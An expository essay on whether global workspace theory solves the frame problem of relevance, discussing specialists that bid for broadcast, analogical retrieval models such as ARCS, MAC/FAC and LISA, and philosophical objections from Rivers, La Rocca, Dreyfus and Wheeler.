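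The first broadcast is therefore transport's plan to pull the wagon out of the room. This doesn't affect danger, but it does affect support, which applies the rule that things move along with whatever they rest on. Support predicts that the bomb, which the plan doesn't mention, will come out too. It bids 0.85 to broadcast this prediction and wins.

The second broadcast carries that prediction, which gives the danger specialist the fact it was missing. Its bid, a warning to leave the wagon where it is, rises to 0.95. The transport specialist drops its old plan and bids 0.60 for a new one, lifting the battery off the wagon and carrying it. The warning wins the next round, and the new plan can win the one after that. Baars and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 milliseconds per broadcast, so all four take less than a second. The other specialists did not have to wait while colour and counting worked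 on the questions that occupied R1D1 until its bomb went off, the colour of the walls and the turning of the wheels.

The robot needs the broadcast as well as specialists that bid in parallel, because recognizing the danger requires combining three pieces of information (the plan, the bomb's position and what bombs do), and each starts out in a different specialist. Without the broadcast, each specialist would bid using only its own information. The opening bids would not change, transport would win, and the robot would pull the bomb out behind it, as R1 did.

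A designer who foresaw the problem could connect the support specialist directly to the danger specialist. Covering every such case, however, would require connecting each specialist to every other. For n specialists, that takes n(n − 1) one-way connections, which is 20 for five specialists and 999,000 for a thousand. A workspace needs one connection from each specialist and one back to it, or 2n in total, which is 10 for five and 2,000 for a thousand. However, it can send out only one message at a time.

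The example also shows how a workspace could reach a belief that wasn't stored in memory. The robot had no stored prediction that the bomb would move, and the support specialist derived it only when the broadcast plan triggered it. The woman with the errand at the bank could reach her conclusion in the same way, with one broadcast for each step from the banks to the patron saint, to his feast day and to Monday. She would follow a single chain of thought instead of exploring a million. But each step would have to win its competition for broadcast. If the thought of Saint George lost to the thought of what to buy for dinner, she would go to the bank without realizing it was closed.

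All this assumes that the bids are about the right size, and in a real system something would have to make them so.

### Language, hubs and passing coalitions

Specialists that handle very different kinds of information may need a common format to share it. In 2003, Carruthers proposed that natural language serves as this format, an idea that Shanahan and Baars describe as somewhat like their own. For example, one faculty might deal with the shape of a room and another with the colours of its walls, and the sentence "the keys are to the left of the blue wall" combines the two. According to Schneider, Carruthers later made global workspace theory part of his account of the mind as a collection of modules.

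Shanahan and Baars leave open whether the workspace's format is language or something more like perception, with something like images and sounds. Their argument requires only a set of neurons whose state can affect many parts of the brain at once and be affected by them. This seems wise, because animals also have to notice what matters, and a workspace that ran only on language would be of no use to them. Baars and colleagues suggest that the capacity may have evolved because animals have to resolve ambiguities quickly in a world full of unpredictable dangers.

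Schneider went further and identified Fodor's central system with the workspace. Fodor had likened the central system to a computer's central processor, which executes one command after another. Dennett mocked this idea as a "Boss agent of ominous authority", because it gives the hardest work in the mind to a part that nobody has explained. Schneider replies that a workspace has no boss. To find what is relevant to a given fact, many unconscious processes search in parallel and compete, and deliberate thought is the sequence of their winning results. Dennett, a critic of Fodor's approach, later relied on a workspace in his own theory of consciousness, so he agrees on this point with Schneider, who defends the approach.

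Schneider's description also adds feedback. Information stays active in the workspace as long as the brain's reward signals support it, and otherwise something else replaces it by trial and error. This would let the system drop information that turned out to be useless, but it doesn't explain how useful information gets into the workspace. Schneider describes the workspace solution to the relevance problem as only an outline. She thinks an outline is enough to show that human thought is likely to be computation. Engineers have the harder task of building a system that works, although it need not resemble a brain.

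Schneider says that the workspace consists of well-connected regions, or hubs, scattered across the cortex, together with the long nerve fibres that link them. She cites work by Olaf Sporns and colleagues, who mapped these fibres with brain imaging and found a core of highly connected regions that join the brain's larger divisions.

In 2006 Shanahan published a working system to show that the idea would work in practice. It controlled a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze modelled on a 1949 animal experiment. The system combined a global workspace with an inner loop that simulated an action's effects before the robot carried it out, which is roughly what R1 failed to do. It shows that the two parts can work together, but Shanahan describes it as very small and simple, so it doesn't show that they would cope with a large store of knowledge.

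His 2010 book, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, brought this work together with research on the brain's wiring and on how its activity changes over time. Shanahan suspected that the pattern of long-range connections was crucial, because information from many regions has to come together before it can spread out again. On this picture, a coalition of brain processes becomes active together and briefly dominates the rest, then breaks up and another takes its place. The change from one coalition to the next plays the part of a new winner entering the workspace, so the workspace need not be a container into which a winner puts a message. Baars and colleagues describe something similar, with streams of input settling into a state in which one coalition wins and broadcasts.

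If this is right, the brain may not need a separate mechanism to compare bids, because the coalitions could compete by strengthening themselves and suppressing each other. The formula with bᵢ would then describe the outcome of this competition, not a calculation that some part of the brain performs.

### Consciousness and the evidence from brains

Shanahan and Baars end with a tentative suggestion about consciousness, which they limit to biological brains. Global workspace theory holds that a person is conscious of information when it goes out to specialists all over the brain. Shanahan and Baars argue that the same arrangement lets the brain find relevant information without an impossible search, so being conscious of something and finding what is relevant may depend on the same mechanism. It doesn't follow that a machine with a workspace would be conscious, or that a machine would have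 to be conscious to find what is relevant.

Their account of relevance could be right even if the theory of consciousness is wrong. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that what is in the workspace always matches what is conscious. People may have a faint experience of their feet in their shoes all day that affects almost nothing else they do. A speaker's wish to impress colleagues may influence a whole talk without being conscious from moment to moment. In both cases, a workspace could still distribute relevant information.

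Schwitzgebel also describes a disagreement among the theory's supporters that affects the account of relevance. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene holds that information either enters the workspace completely or not at all, whereas Dennett thinks it can be more or less widely available. On Dennett's view, the prediction about the bomb might reach some of the robot's specialists but never the one that handles danger.

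Much of the evidence that brains have a workspace comes from comparing stimuli that people consciously see with identical ones that they don't. In 2001 Dehaene and colleagues used visual masking, in which a second image follows a word so closely that the viewer is not aware of the word. In brain scans, masked words activated only visual areas that process words, but the same words seen consciously also activated large parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, towards the top and front of the brain. Baars reported in 2005 that researchers had replicated this result more than a dozen times with various methods, and that in deep sleep sounds activate only the primary auditory cortex. These results fit the idea of a broadcast, but widespread activity might accompany consciousness without distributing information to the specialists that need it. The contrast may also be less sharp than it seemed.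 *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* reports that frontal and parietal areas also represent unconscious content, in patterns that partly match those for conscious content, and concludes that the workspace theory of the brain may need revision.

In a more demanding test, supporters of the theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on their predictions in advance and left the experiments to neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium. The rival theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network of neurons influences itself as a whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for up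 to a second and a half. As workspace theory predicted, prefrontal activity showed whether a person was seeing a face or an object, even when this did not matter for the task. But it did not show which particular face or object the person was seeing. The theory also predicted bursts of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and when it vanished, but in the planned analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. Integrated information theory correctly predicted lasting activity at the back of the brain, but not the lasting synchronization it also requires there. A reply defending workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, objects that people saw every picture clearly, so the experiment could not test the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol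 for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice. These results weaken Shanahan and Baars's argument less than they weaken the theory of consciousness, because the argument needs competition and broadcast somewhere in the brain, not a particular role for the prefrontal cortex. They also give the argument little support, since participants only had to spot a target they had been shown beforehand and never had to work out what was relevant.

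## Analogical reasoning as the test case

Reasoning by analogy requires people to work out what is relevant, and Fodor thought it the purest case of unencapsulated thought. In 1983 he wrote that it depends on "the transfer of information among cognitive domains previously assumed to be irrelevant". The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom to the solar system. Shanahan and Baars agree that analogy is the extreme case. They admit that their inkblot example was not a true analogy, because the blot really is shaped like an elephant, so they turn to computer models of analogy for a stronger argument.

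### Finding a case and lining up its parts

Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, distinguish two steps in analogical reasoning. Access, or retrieval, is finding a familiar case in memory when a new problem comes up. Mapping is working out which parts of the two cases correspond. According to Parsons and Davies (2022), later models have kept this division.

Suppose a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Someone might think of it after remembering a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. Retrieval is remembering the story, and mapping is matching the fortress to the tumour and the soldiers to the rays.

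In an experiment by Mark Keane, participants read a story one to three days before they saw the tumour problem. Of those who read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88% retrieved the story, compared with only 12% of those who read about the general. Once Keane had reminded them of the story, about 86% of each group found the solution, so the general's story was just as useful but much harder to retrieve.

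In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of mapping, each element pairs with at most one other, and if two statements correspond, so do their parts. A good mapping also preserves a connected system of relations. Rutherford's analogy, for example, keeps the fact that a lighter body revolves around a heavier one that attracts it, and drops the sun's temperature. Mapping can be laborious, but both cases are already at hand. Shanahan and Baars therefore locate the frame problem in retrieval, where any memory might be the useful one. They quote a description of retrieval as getting what you want from memory "without getting more than you can use".

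### ARCS and MAC/FAC

ARCS, a retrieval program that Paul Thagard, Keith Holyoak and colleagues published in 1990, first collects stored cases whose concepts are similar in meaning to those of the new case. It then builds a network of possible correspondences between the new case and the stored ones, and the network settles on the combination that best satisfies the rules of mapping.

Let n be the number of stored cases and m the number of propositions (single statements, such as "the planet revolves around the sun") in the largest case. In the worst case, building the network on a serial machine takes on the order of

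n²m⁴

steps. Doubling the number of memories multiplies the work by four, and doubling their length multiplies it by sixteen. Parallel hardware might speed this up, but the designers claimed that advantage only for the settling of the network. The task still counts as tractable in the technical sense, but Shanahan and Baars call the formula worrisome for a very large n, which is "precisely what the frame problem is all about".

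*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994), short for "many are called, few are chosen", avoids most of this work with a two-stage design. The first stage reduces each case to a list of how often each concept occurs. To compare two cases, the program multiplies their counts for each concept and adds up the products. In the paper's lists, "cause" occurs twice for the solar system and once for the atom, and "mass" occurs twice for both, so these two concepts contribute 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6. The total for all shared concepts is 14, which becomes about 0.69 when scaled so that identical lists score 1.

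This filter ignores how the concepts fit together, so a story in which a dog bites a man scores the same as one in which a man bites a dog. The filter sends the best match and everything within 10% of it to the second stage, which examines them with a full structural matcher, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME).

Shanahan and Baars say that MAC/FAC would take time of order m in the worst case on fully parallel hardware, regardless of n. Forbus and colleagues gave that figure for the first phase of SME's work, not for MAC/FAC's filter. They also thought it implausible that a brain could run a structural matcher on every stored memory quickly enough. Shanahan and Baars's conclusion still holds, because the filter is simpler than SME and only the filter has to run on every stored memory.

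The figures below assume cases of ten propositions and a slow machine that takes a thousand steps a second. Comparing two lists takes ten steps, and a knockout tournament picks the best score. Since the formulas leave out constant factors, only the rough sizes matter.

| Stored cases | ARCS network, one processor | MAC filter, one processor | MAC filter, one processor per case |
|---|---|---|---|
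| 100 | 28 hours | 1 second | 0.017 seconds |
| 10,000 | 32 years | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.024 seconds |
| 1 million | 317,000 years | 2.8 hours | 0.030 seconds |

Much of the time saved comes from a comparison that needs less computation, not from parallel hardware. Forbus and colleagues ran both programs on the same ordinary computer, gave each a memory of 100 of Aesop's fables, and tested them with variants of the sour grapes fable. Both found the original, ARCS in about 80 to 120 seconds and MAC/FAC in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. When the researchers added 25 Shakespeare plays to the memory, one variant led ARCS to rank *The Taming of the Shrew* first, while MAC/FAC still found the fable.

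Parallel hardware cuts the time for a million cases from hours to a fraction of a second, but it requires a million matchers and a selector to compare their scores. As with a workspace's specialists, the hardware spreads the work without reducing it, and every new memory needs another matcher. A brain may have enough neurons for this. If a matcher took a thousand neurons, a million matchers would use a billion, or about 1% of the brain's total. Forbus and colleagues also note that some neural networks can find the stored list closest to a given one, so storage and matching might share the same units.

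A larger memory could also overload the second stage. In one test, the researchers stored the fables together with a story about a hawk called Karla, and gave MAC/FAC an analogous story. Seven candidates passed the filter. After the researchers added the plays, twelve of the 126 memories passed. At that rate, about 95,000 out of a million memories would reach the computationally intensive matcher. Forbus and colleagues mention capping the number, which would keep the second stage fast but could exclude a good analogy that shares few concepts with the new case.

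### LISA and its likeness to a workspace

Hummel and Holyoak instead objected that these programs demand far more working memory than people have. SME and ACME, the mapping program on which ARCS builds, both form very many possible matches and then discard most of them. ACME can also find mappings more easily than people do. One puzzle describes three boys as smart, tall or timid and three dogs as hungry, friendly or frisky, and asks which boy corresponds to which dog purely from the pattern of adjectives. ACME solves this as easily as a meaningful analogy. Six of eight students solved it within three minutes, but people seem to do it by testing one pairing after another, as they would with a logic puzzle.

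Their own model, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), represents a proposition as a pattern of activity in units that stand for features of meaning. When LISA represents "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in step with those for the lover role, and the units for Mary fire in step with those for the beloved role, but the two groups fire out of step with each other. Only a few groups can stay out of step at the same time, which limits how much LISA can represent at once.

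LISA maps serially, activating the propositions of the current problem one at a time. All the propositions in long-term memory respond at once to each resulting pattern of activation, according to the features they share with it, so retrieval is parallel. Hummel and Holyoak give no formal complexity analysis, but Shanahan and Baars infer that, with enough parallel hardware, retrieval time would not grow with the number of memories.

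They also match the parts of LISA to those of a global workspace. The active proposition corresponds to the contents of the workspace, its effect on long-term memory to the broadcast, and the stored propositions to unconscious specialists. LISA's limited working memory, which takes one proposition after another, corresponds to the workspace's limited capacity.

The argument depends heavily on this match, because Shanahan and Baars concede that other parallel designs would fit MAC/FAC as well as a workspace does. They consider LISA arguably the most psychologically plausible model of the time, and they think it is no coincidence that the same features make it plausible and make it resemble a workspace. This is some evidence that human analogy passes through a limited, serial stage. Hummel and Holyoak also cite a finding that fits a workspace, which is that people are more likely to recall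 a case when no other stored case matches the problem better, as they would if memories competed.

The resemblance contributes less to solving the frame problem, because LISA uses serial processing mainly for mapping, while the frame problem lies in retrieval. For retrieval, LISA needs only a memory that compares every item with the same cue at once, which many parallel designs have. A serial stage might still help by changing the cue. "The doctor has a ray" may not retrieve the fortress story, but "one strong force would do damage on the way" may retrieve it a moment later. Shanahan and Baars don't make this argument, and it would need evidence that changing cues find remote analogies that a single rich cue would miss.

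LISA's stored propositions are also much simpler than the specialists in a workspace. They respond to shared features, whereas the support specialist in the bomb example applied a rule to derive a prediction that wasn't already stored. A model of analogy can't show that such specialists would bid at the right moment.

How well people retrieve analogies matters here too. In the experiment that Forbus and colleagues used to test MAC/FAC, participants read 32 stories. Later they read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the original stories they were reminded of. The table shows how often they recalled the matching story. The events were similar in every matched pair.

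| What else the two stories shared | Proportion recalled |
|---|---|
| Similar characters and objects, and the same deeper structure | 56% |
| Similar characters and objects only | 53% |
| The same deeper structure only | 12% |
| Neither | 9% |

People judged that pairs sharing only characters and objects were a poor basis for inference, although these came to mind almost as often as any others. MAC/FAC reproduces this ordering in retrieval, so it fits people partly by returning superficial matches. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* reports that researchers later disputed the finding that people often miss useful analogies and rely on surface features for retrieval. If the finding holds, the transfer between remote domains that impressed Fodor is rarer than his argument suggests, and an account of the mind has less to explain. But a model could then match human retrieval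 closely without being good at finding what is relevant.

People are better at retrieving a relevant earlier case when they have stored the right description of it. In another study, students read three problems from different domains, all with the same structure as the tumour problem, and answered questions that drew attention to what the three had in common. A week later, 74% solved the tumour problem without a hint.

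### Descriptions that someone has already prepared

That dependence is the basis of an objection to this family of models. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so a modeller cannot justify ready-made descriptions by assuming that some other module would supply them. Desai (1997) argues in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* that if a program receives just the right information in just the right form, someone has already done the difficult part. A description of life that makes "life is a journey" easy to map is unlikely to work for "life is a bed of roses". Similarly, the program needs to treat heat as an object that moves when heat flows from coffee to an ice cube, but for "coffee is like a drug", heat seems to be only an attribute of the coffee, which the program should ignore.

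In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) reply that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches. Karla's story is an example, since its encoding records that the hawk's feathers are black, long and soft. Forbus and colleagues add that other programs, built for other purposes, produced some of the inputs.

Their best example is Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which learns physical theories by analogy. PHINEAS was given a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water, but no theory of heat. It retrieved a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and used SME to infer a similar process with temperature in place of pressure. Then it checked the hypothesis against its background knowledge and made further comparisons to fill the gaps, such as what the heat flowed through. PHINEAS alternates between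 mapping and building descriptions, so the two can influence each other and still be separate processes. This answers the claim that they are inseparable in principle.

Forbus and colleagues also criticize Copycat, the critics' own program, which solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds its description of the letters while it looks for a match, but its designers decided by hand which concepts could stand in for each other, and how easily. In a review of Douglas Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) mentions a similar potential criticism of codelets, the small programs that do the work in Hofstadter's models, because a designer codes them in advance.

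Neither program settles the question of retrieval. Copycat retrieves nothing, since it is given all the strings at the start. PHINEAS finds old cases through an index whose vocabulary is specific to physics, and Forbus and colleagues call this index the program's least psychologically plausible part. The reply is therefore weakest on retrieval, which is where Shanahan and Baars locate the frame problem.

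The medicine robot could run into the same difficulty, as could any program that decides moral questions by comparing them with stored cases. Suppose staff once told the robot to wait outside the chapel until a service ended. That episode would be a good guide to what it should do at the grieving family's door. But if the robot describes the room as one bed, five people and a clear path, the closest match will be a busy ward that it crossed without trouble. If the description includes silence and people in distress, the chapel could be the closest match. Faster matchers would not help, because they compare only the descriptions they receive, and a robot that includes distress in the description has already noticed much of what matters.

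## What makes a specialist's bid the right one

A workspace could do some of this noticing, because its specialists can react to a scene before anyone has described it for them. But a specialist for distress helps the medicine robot only if it bids strongly at the grieving family's door and doesn't bid when a patient is grumbling about lunch. In an invented example like the one with the bomb, the danger specialist bids strongly at the right moment because the writer decided it would. A real system needs something that makes bids rise and fall when they should. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, but they don't explain how it would get that rating right.

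### An unlimited supply of specialists

Hankins, on Conscious Entities, objects that the proposal replaces the impossible demand for unlimited time, which Dennett's robots faced, with an equally impossible demand for unlimited specialists. A set that covered everything would include a specialist for noticing that the bomb is coming too, but also one for noticing that the wheels turn fewer times than there are walls. Many of these specialists would signal constantly and drown out the warning about the bomb. If the designer admits only relevant specialists, or the workspace accepts only relevant signals, something must first determine what is relevant, which was the original problem.

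Lloyd Rice, a commenter on the post, replied that a person's experience limits the number of specialists, however many logical possibilities there are. He roughly estimated several thousand, not millions. He also pointed out that a specialist built like a neural network can respond to approximate matches, so one specialist for things that rest on other things could handle a bomb on a wagon, a cat on a blanket and a spoon in a cup. Nobody would need a specialist for comparing wheels with walls, since such comparisons are almost never useful.

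This answers the demand for infinitely many specialists well, although the estimate is only a guess. It helps less against drowning out, because a specialist that accepts approximate matches will sometimes respond to the wrong thing.

How much harm this does depends on how the workspace picks a winner. If it simply takes the highest bid, a thousand bids of 0.05 cannot drown out a bid of 0.95, because bids don't add up. The danger is that one irrelevant specialist will bid far too high. Suppose each irrelevant specialist outbids the relevant one by mistake once in a thousand competitions, independently of the others. With N irrelevant specialists, the relevant one wins with probability

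0.999ᴺ.

If each irrelevant specialist independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outbidding the relevant one, the relevant specialist wins about 90% of competitions against 100 irrelevant specialists and 37% against 1,000. Against 10,000, it wins about once in 22,000 competitions. For it to win 90% of the time against 10,000, each of them could outbid it only about once in 95,000 competitions, so a larger collection of specialists needs more accurate ones.

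Frequent competitions make random mistakes less serious. With 1,000 irrelevant specialists, the relevant one would wait just under three rounds on average, or about half a second at the slower of the speeds Baars and colleagues estimate. But a specialist that always bids too high in a certain kind of situation will win every round, so waiting won't help. The system would need a way to detect the fault and lower that specialist's bids.

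Hankins considers a more hopeful comparison with the immune system, crediting the idea to Edelman. The antibodies a body will need can't be determined in advance, so it makes many random variants and multiplies any that find a match. Specialists might also arise from chance connections between neurons, and the useful ones might spread. But Hankins thinks the immune system has a much simpler test, because it has to react against anything foreign, whereas a mind needs responses that are relevant to the situation.

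The number of specialists also matters when several have to work together. Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, says the workspace has "not quite" fully resolved the frame problem. In a familiar situation, specialists can bid alongside their usual partners. A new idea may need specialists that have never worked together, so the brain has to find a good combination. A thousand specialists can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

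Shanahan's answer has two parts, upbringing and the competition itself. Parents and teachers choose tasks, demonstrate and correct, which brings the right processes together in a child's brain and leaves fewer combinations to search. In the competition, many coalitions form and break up in parallel. Shanahan says that relevance is "the deciding factor in this battle", but relevance is what needed explaining. Wheeler makes a similar complaint about more orthodox theories, that saying only that intelligent agents are set up to retrieve whatever suits the context restates the achievement to be explained. The point about upbringing is more informative, because it traces the child's sense of relevance to people who already have one.

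### A common scale and a common format

Even if every specialist ranked the things in its own domain perfectly, the wrong specialist could still win. Suppose a specialist for smells bids 0.30 for a faint smell of smoke and 0.45 for a strong one, while a specialist for music bids 0.50 whenever it recognizes a tune. Strong smoke loses to the tune. If the bids for smells were twice as high, strong smoke would still rank above faint smoke, but both would beat the tune. Nothing within the domain of smells can settle which set of bids is better.

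Shanahan and Baars therefore need a common scale for the bids, but they don't propose a unit. La Rocca (2016), in *El problema de la relevancia bajo el reflector* ("The problem of relevance under the spotlight"), discusses Baars and Franklin's description of winning coalitions as important, urgent, novel, unexpected, loud or bright. La Rocca asks how a population of neurons could be loud or unexpected. Even if the words describe the stimulus rather than the neurons, the list doesn't determine how to weigh novelty against urgency.

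Learning could supply a unit. After each broadcast, the system could score how well things went and move the winner's bid in that kind of situation towards the score. If b is the bid, r the score and η the size of the step, the rule is

new b = b + η(r − b).

With η = 0.1, a specialist that starts at 0.20 and always earns a score of 1 will bid 0.28 after one win and about 0.72 after ten. Over time, each bid approaches the average benefit of broadcasting that information, measured in the same unit for smoke and for music. However, the rule corrects a specialist's bid only after it wins, so the system would sometimes have to let low bidders win. The rule also depends on r, and something outside the rule has to determine what counts as going well.

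Other specialists could provide a further check. La Rocca quotes Baars as saying in 1988 that the winning input is the one with the most support from the systems that would receive it. A single specialist that bids too high would then do less harm. But this rule favours information that many specialists can use. The prediction that the bomb would come out with the wagon mattered mainly to the danger specialist, so it might have lost to something mildly relevant to all of them.

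The messages between specialists raise a similar difficulty. Rice asked what code a visual process could send that would mean anything to an auditory one. Shanahan and Baars reply that their argument does not depend on the format. Hankins objects that readers can do without the details but need some reason to believe that a solution exists.

Shanahan and Baars offer a clue when they say it is better to think of a brain area that receives a broadcast as sharing mutual information with the sender, since it will not usually copy the sender's pattern of activity. Sharing mutual information means that the state of one area reduces uncertainty about the state of the other. Each receiver could then respond in its own way, without all of them sharing a single language. Later in the discussion, Rice similarly suggested that a layer of connections between specialists could recode their messages, which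 might be little more than a notice that one has found something and a signal for others to start.

A bare notice that the support specialist is active is enough for an alarm, but it would not have saved the robot from the bomb, because the danger specialist needed the information that the bomb would move. Shanahan's later book describes a limit on when such content can pass between specialists. In its example, a boy loads a toy catapult with a lump of toy bricks instead of the usual foam balls. He can do so because the processes for picking up and handling bricks fit together with those for loading and firing. He would never consider loading a garden rake. If specialists can combine only where their outputs fit together, the format of those outputs partly determines what a system can notice. People describe what they see and reach for what they hear, so brains evidently do much of the translation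 between formats, but that doesn't tell an engineer how to build a system that does it.

### Norms of relevance

A system could overcome all these difficulties and still leave the epistemological question unanswered. Rivers (2018) takes up that question in a philosophy master's thesis, *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?* According to Rivers, the theory offers parallel processing, which gives a system speed; broadcast, which gives it access to the information it needs; and "chaotic itinerancy", the way brain activity wanders from one temporarily stable pattern to another, which lets it synthesize information. Rivers argues that these do not supply the norms by which a system can recognize relevance, and concludes that the theory does not enable a system to recognize any relevant information.

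Suppose we swap the bids of the danger and colour specialists in the robot that is in the room with the bomb. The new robot is just as fast, its specialists have the same access to one another's results, and it can combine those results in the same ways. But it broadcasts the colour of the walls while it pulls out the bomb. Its architecture is the same as that of the robot that survives, so the architecture alone cannot explain why one set of bids is right and the other wrong.

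Rivers's conclusion goes further than this case supports. A pocket calculator contains no theory of what makes a sum correct, but it adds correctly because its designers knew the standard and built it to meet that standard. A workspace with well-adjusted bids could likewise respond to relevant information without containing any norms of relevance. The theory of the workspace would be incomplete, since it would not explain what standard the bids had been adjusted to meet, but the system could still work well.

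La Rocca is more favourable and argues that the theory is a promising answer to both the computational and the epistemological question. La Rocca's computational argument is much the same as Shanahan and Baars's. La Rocca adds that a solution to the logical frame problem would also solve the computational one, but this doesn't follow, because the logics that solved the logical problem derive the consequences of facts that a programmer has already selected.

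On the epistemological side, La Rocca says that networks of neurons constantly attach positive or negative values to stimuli, which an animal must do quickly to survive. Specialists then "vote" on the winner, and the result reflects the animal's goals, its emotions and how new the situation is. La Rocca concedes that this does not make matters much clearer and turns to neuroscience. Active neurons signal inhibitory neurons, which silence rival groups, so one content dominates and the animal can act with reasonable success. Inhibition may well explain why only one content wins. But in the robot with the exchanged bids, it would silence the danger specialist as effectively as it silenced the colour specialist in the original.

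La Rocca also distinguishes how thinking ought to work from how it does work. The relevance problem seems insoluble if a thinker ought to review all the available information. Nobody does this, and La Rocca thinks a solution should describe what people actually do. Deise (2008), in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, similarly argues that Fodor relied on a norm of rationality that no one could satisfy. Deise would replace it with one that could be satisfied at least in principle, and uses Baars's theory to outline how a mind might meet the remaining engineering challenges.

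Both are right that an impossible demand is a poor test of a theory. But if we use the more modest standard of "reasonable success", we still need to say what counts as success, and La Rocca admits that nobody has yet given an adequate account of what relevance is.

For a narrow task, a designer can supply the standard. If the robot's job is to leave the room undamaged with its battery, the designer can judge any bid by whether the broadcast made that outcome more likely. Better training could then correct specialists that bid too high, scales that don't match and messages that receivers misread. Training cannot supply the standard, because it needs one before it can begin. In the learning rule, the standard is whatever determines r.

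Every other mechanism has the same limitation. A complete description of how a central processor, an index or a neural network selects information would not settle whether it selects the right information. Rivers's objection is therefore no reason to prefer a rival architecture, but it does count against the claim that a workspace is a complete answer. Shanahan and Baars come close to that claim when they end by declaring the spectre of the frame problem "dissolved".

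### Skill and concern

Dreyfus thought the mistake came earlier, in the idea that a mind first receives neutral data and then has to decide what the data mean for it. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that people first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and need an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. On this view, people are always in a situation that already matters to them, so they never have to add relevance to a list of bare facts.

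According to Wheeler, Dreyfus had several reasons for doubting that stored representations could produce the same result. Everyday things are connected in too many ways to write down. Wheeler's computer is connected to the paper he is writing on it, to computer games, to negotiations with his son about how long he may play them, and so to being a good parent. Knowing how to deal with such things is also a skill, which Dreyfus thought no collection of facts could replace. Finally, Dreyfus saw a regress in recognizing contexts. A program can recognize two dots as eyes only if it already takes the picture to be a face, and it can pick out the face only if it has a wider setting, such as a home, where it can expect faces.

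Dreyfus's alternative was what Cappuccio and Wheeler describe as "absorbed coping", a skilful and fluid adjustment to changing circumstances that doesn't use representations. Wheeler is very sympathetic to this idea but considers it incomplete, because cognitive scientists need to know what kind of machine could cope this way.

Wheeler's example of such a machine is a robot that Barbara Webb modelled on the female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the singer vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns to that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link hearing to movement, and their activity rises and fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the right song. A sound with another rhythm doesn't steer the cricket, so it doesn't have to classify sounds and dismiss the irrelevant ones. Wheeler says such a mechanism has its context built in, because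 it works only in the situation it is for.

A specialist in a workspace can work in much the same way. One that detects elephant shapes responds to them directly, without first receiving a neutral inkblot and looking up a rule about whether elephants matter. This makes a workspace less vulnerable to Dreyfus's regress than Dennett's third robot. But such a close fit also limits what the cricket can learn. Shanahan points out that it could not learn to use the same process to find food that made a distinctive noise, because hearing the song and turning towards it are parts of one indivisible activity.

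Wheeler therefore divides the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine acts flexibly within a given context, and he thinks collections of special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's may solve it. The inter-context problem is how it adapts to new contexts when nobody can say how many there might be. Wheeler's proposal for the second problem is "continuous reciprocal causation", in which many parts of a system influence one another at the same time, so that none has a fixed role. Shanahan regards this as close to the idea of coalitions that form and dissolve. Wheeler presents it as only the beginning of a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreyfus's verdict that the early robots of the kind that inspired it "finesse rather than solve" the problem.

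Rietveld, who discusses the disagreement between Wheeler and Dreyfus, describes relevance in terms of possibilities for action that attract a person. His desk has an apple to eat, a glass of water to drink and e-mail to check, and he sometimes turns from typing to one of these without thinking about it. A commenter on Conscious Entities gave the simpler example of an amoeba. Because it needs food, it follows a trail of nutrients and ignores light, without ever having to work out that light is irrelevant.

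This is at least the beginning of a standard, which the workspace theory lacks. Something is relevant if it bears on what an agent needs or cares about, and r in the learning rule could measure how well those concerns are met. That may be enough for an amoeba. But people can care about the wrong things, or overlook something because they don't care about it, and by a standard based only on their present concerns, neither would be a mistake. This objection is especially serious in moral cases.

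### Emotions

Emotions seem well suited to turning concerns into bids. In 1987 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions control which features of a situation stand out, so people don't have to retrieve information before they can tell whether it is relevant. In a workspace, emotions could also provide the missing common scale, since fear of smoke and pleasure in a tune could compete by strength. *The role of emotions in solving the frame problem* argues that two kinds of emotion, perceptual and cognitive, are together enough to explain how people solve the frame problem.

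Much of the evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. They could still reason about means and ends, but they made poor decisions about their own lives, and sometimes could not decide at all. Damasio suggested that they had lost the use of "somatic markers", good or bad feelings that people come to attach to options through experience, and that quickly rule some options out. Dylan Evans added that people rely on emotions to know when to stop exploring the consequences of an action, much as a chess program relies on a test for when a line of play is good enough.

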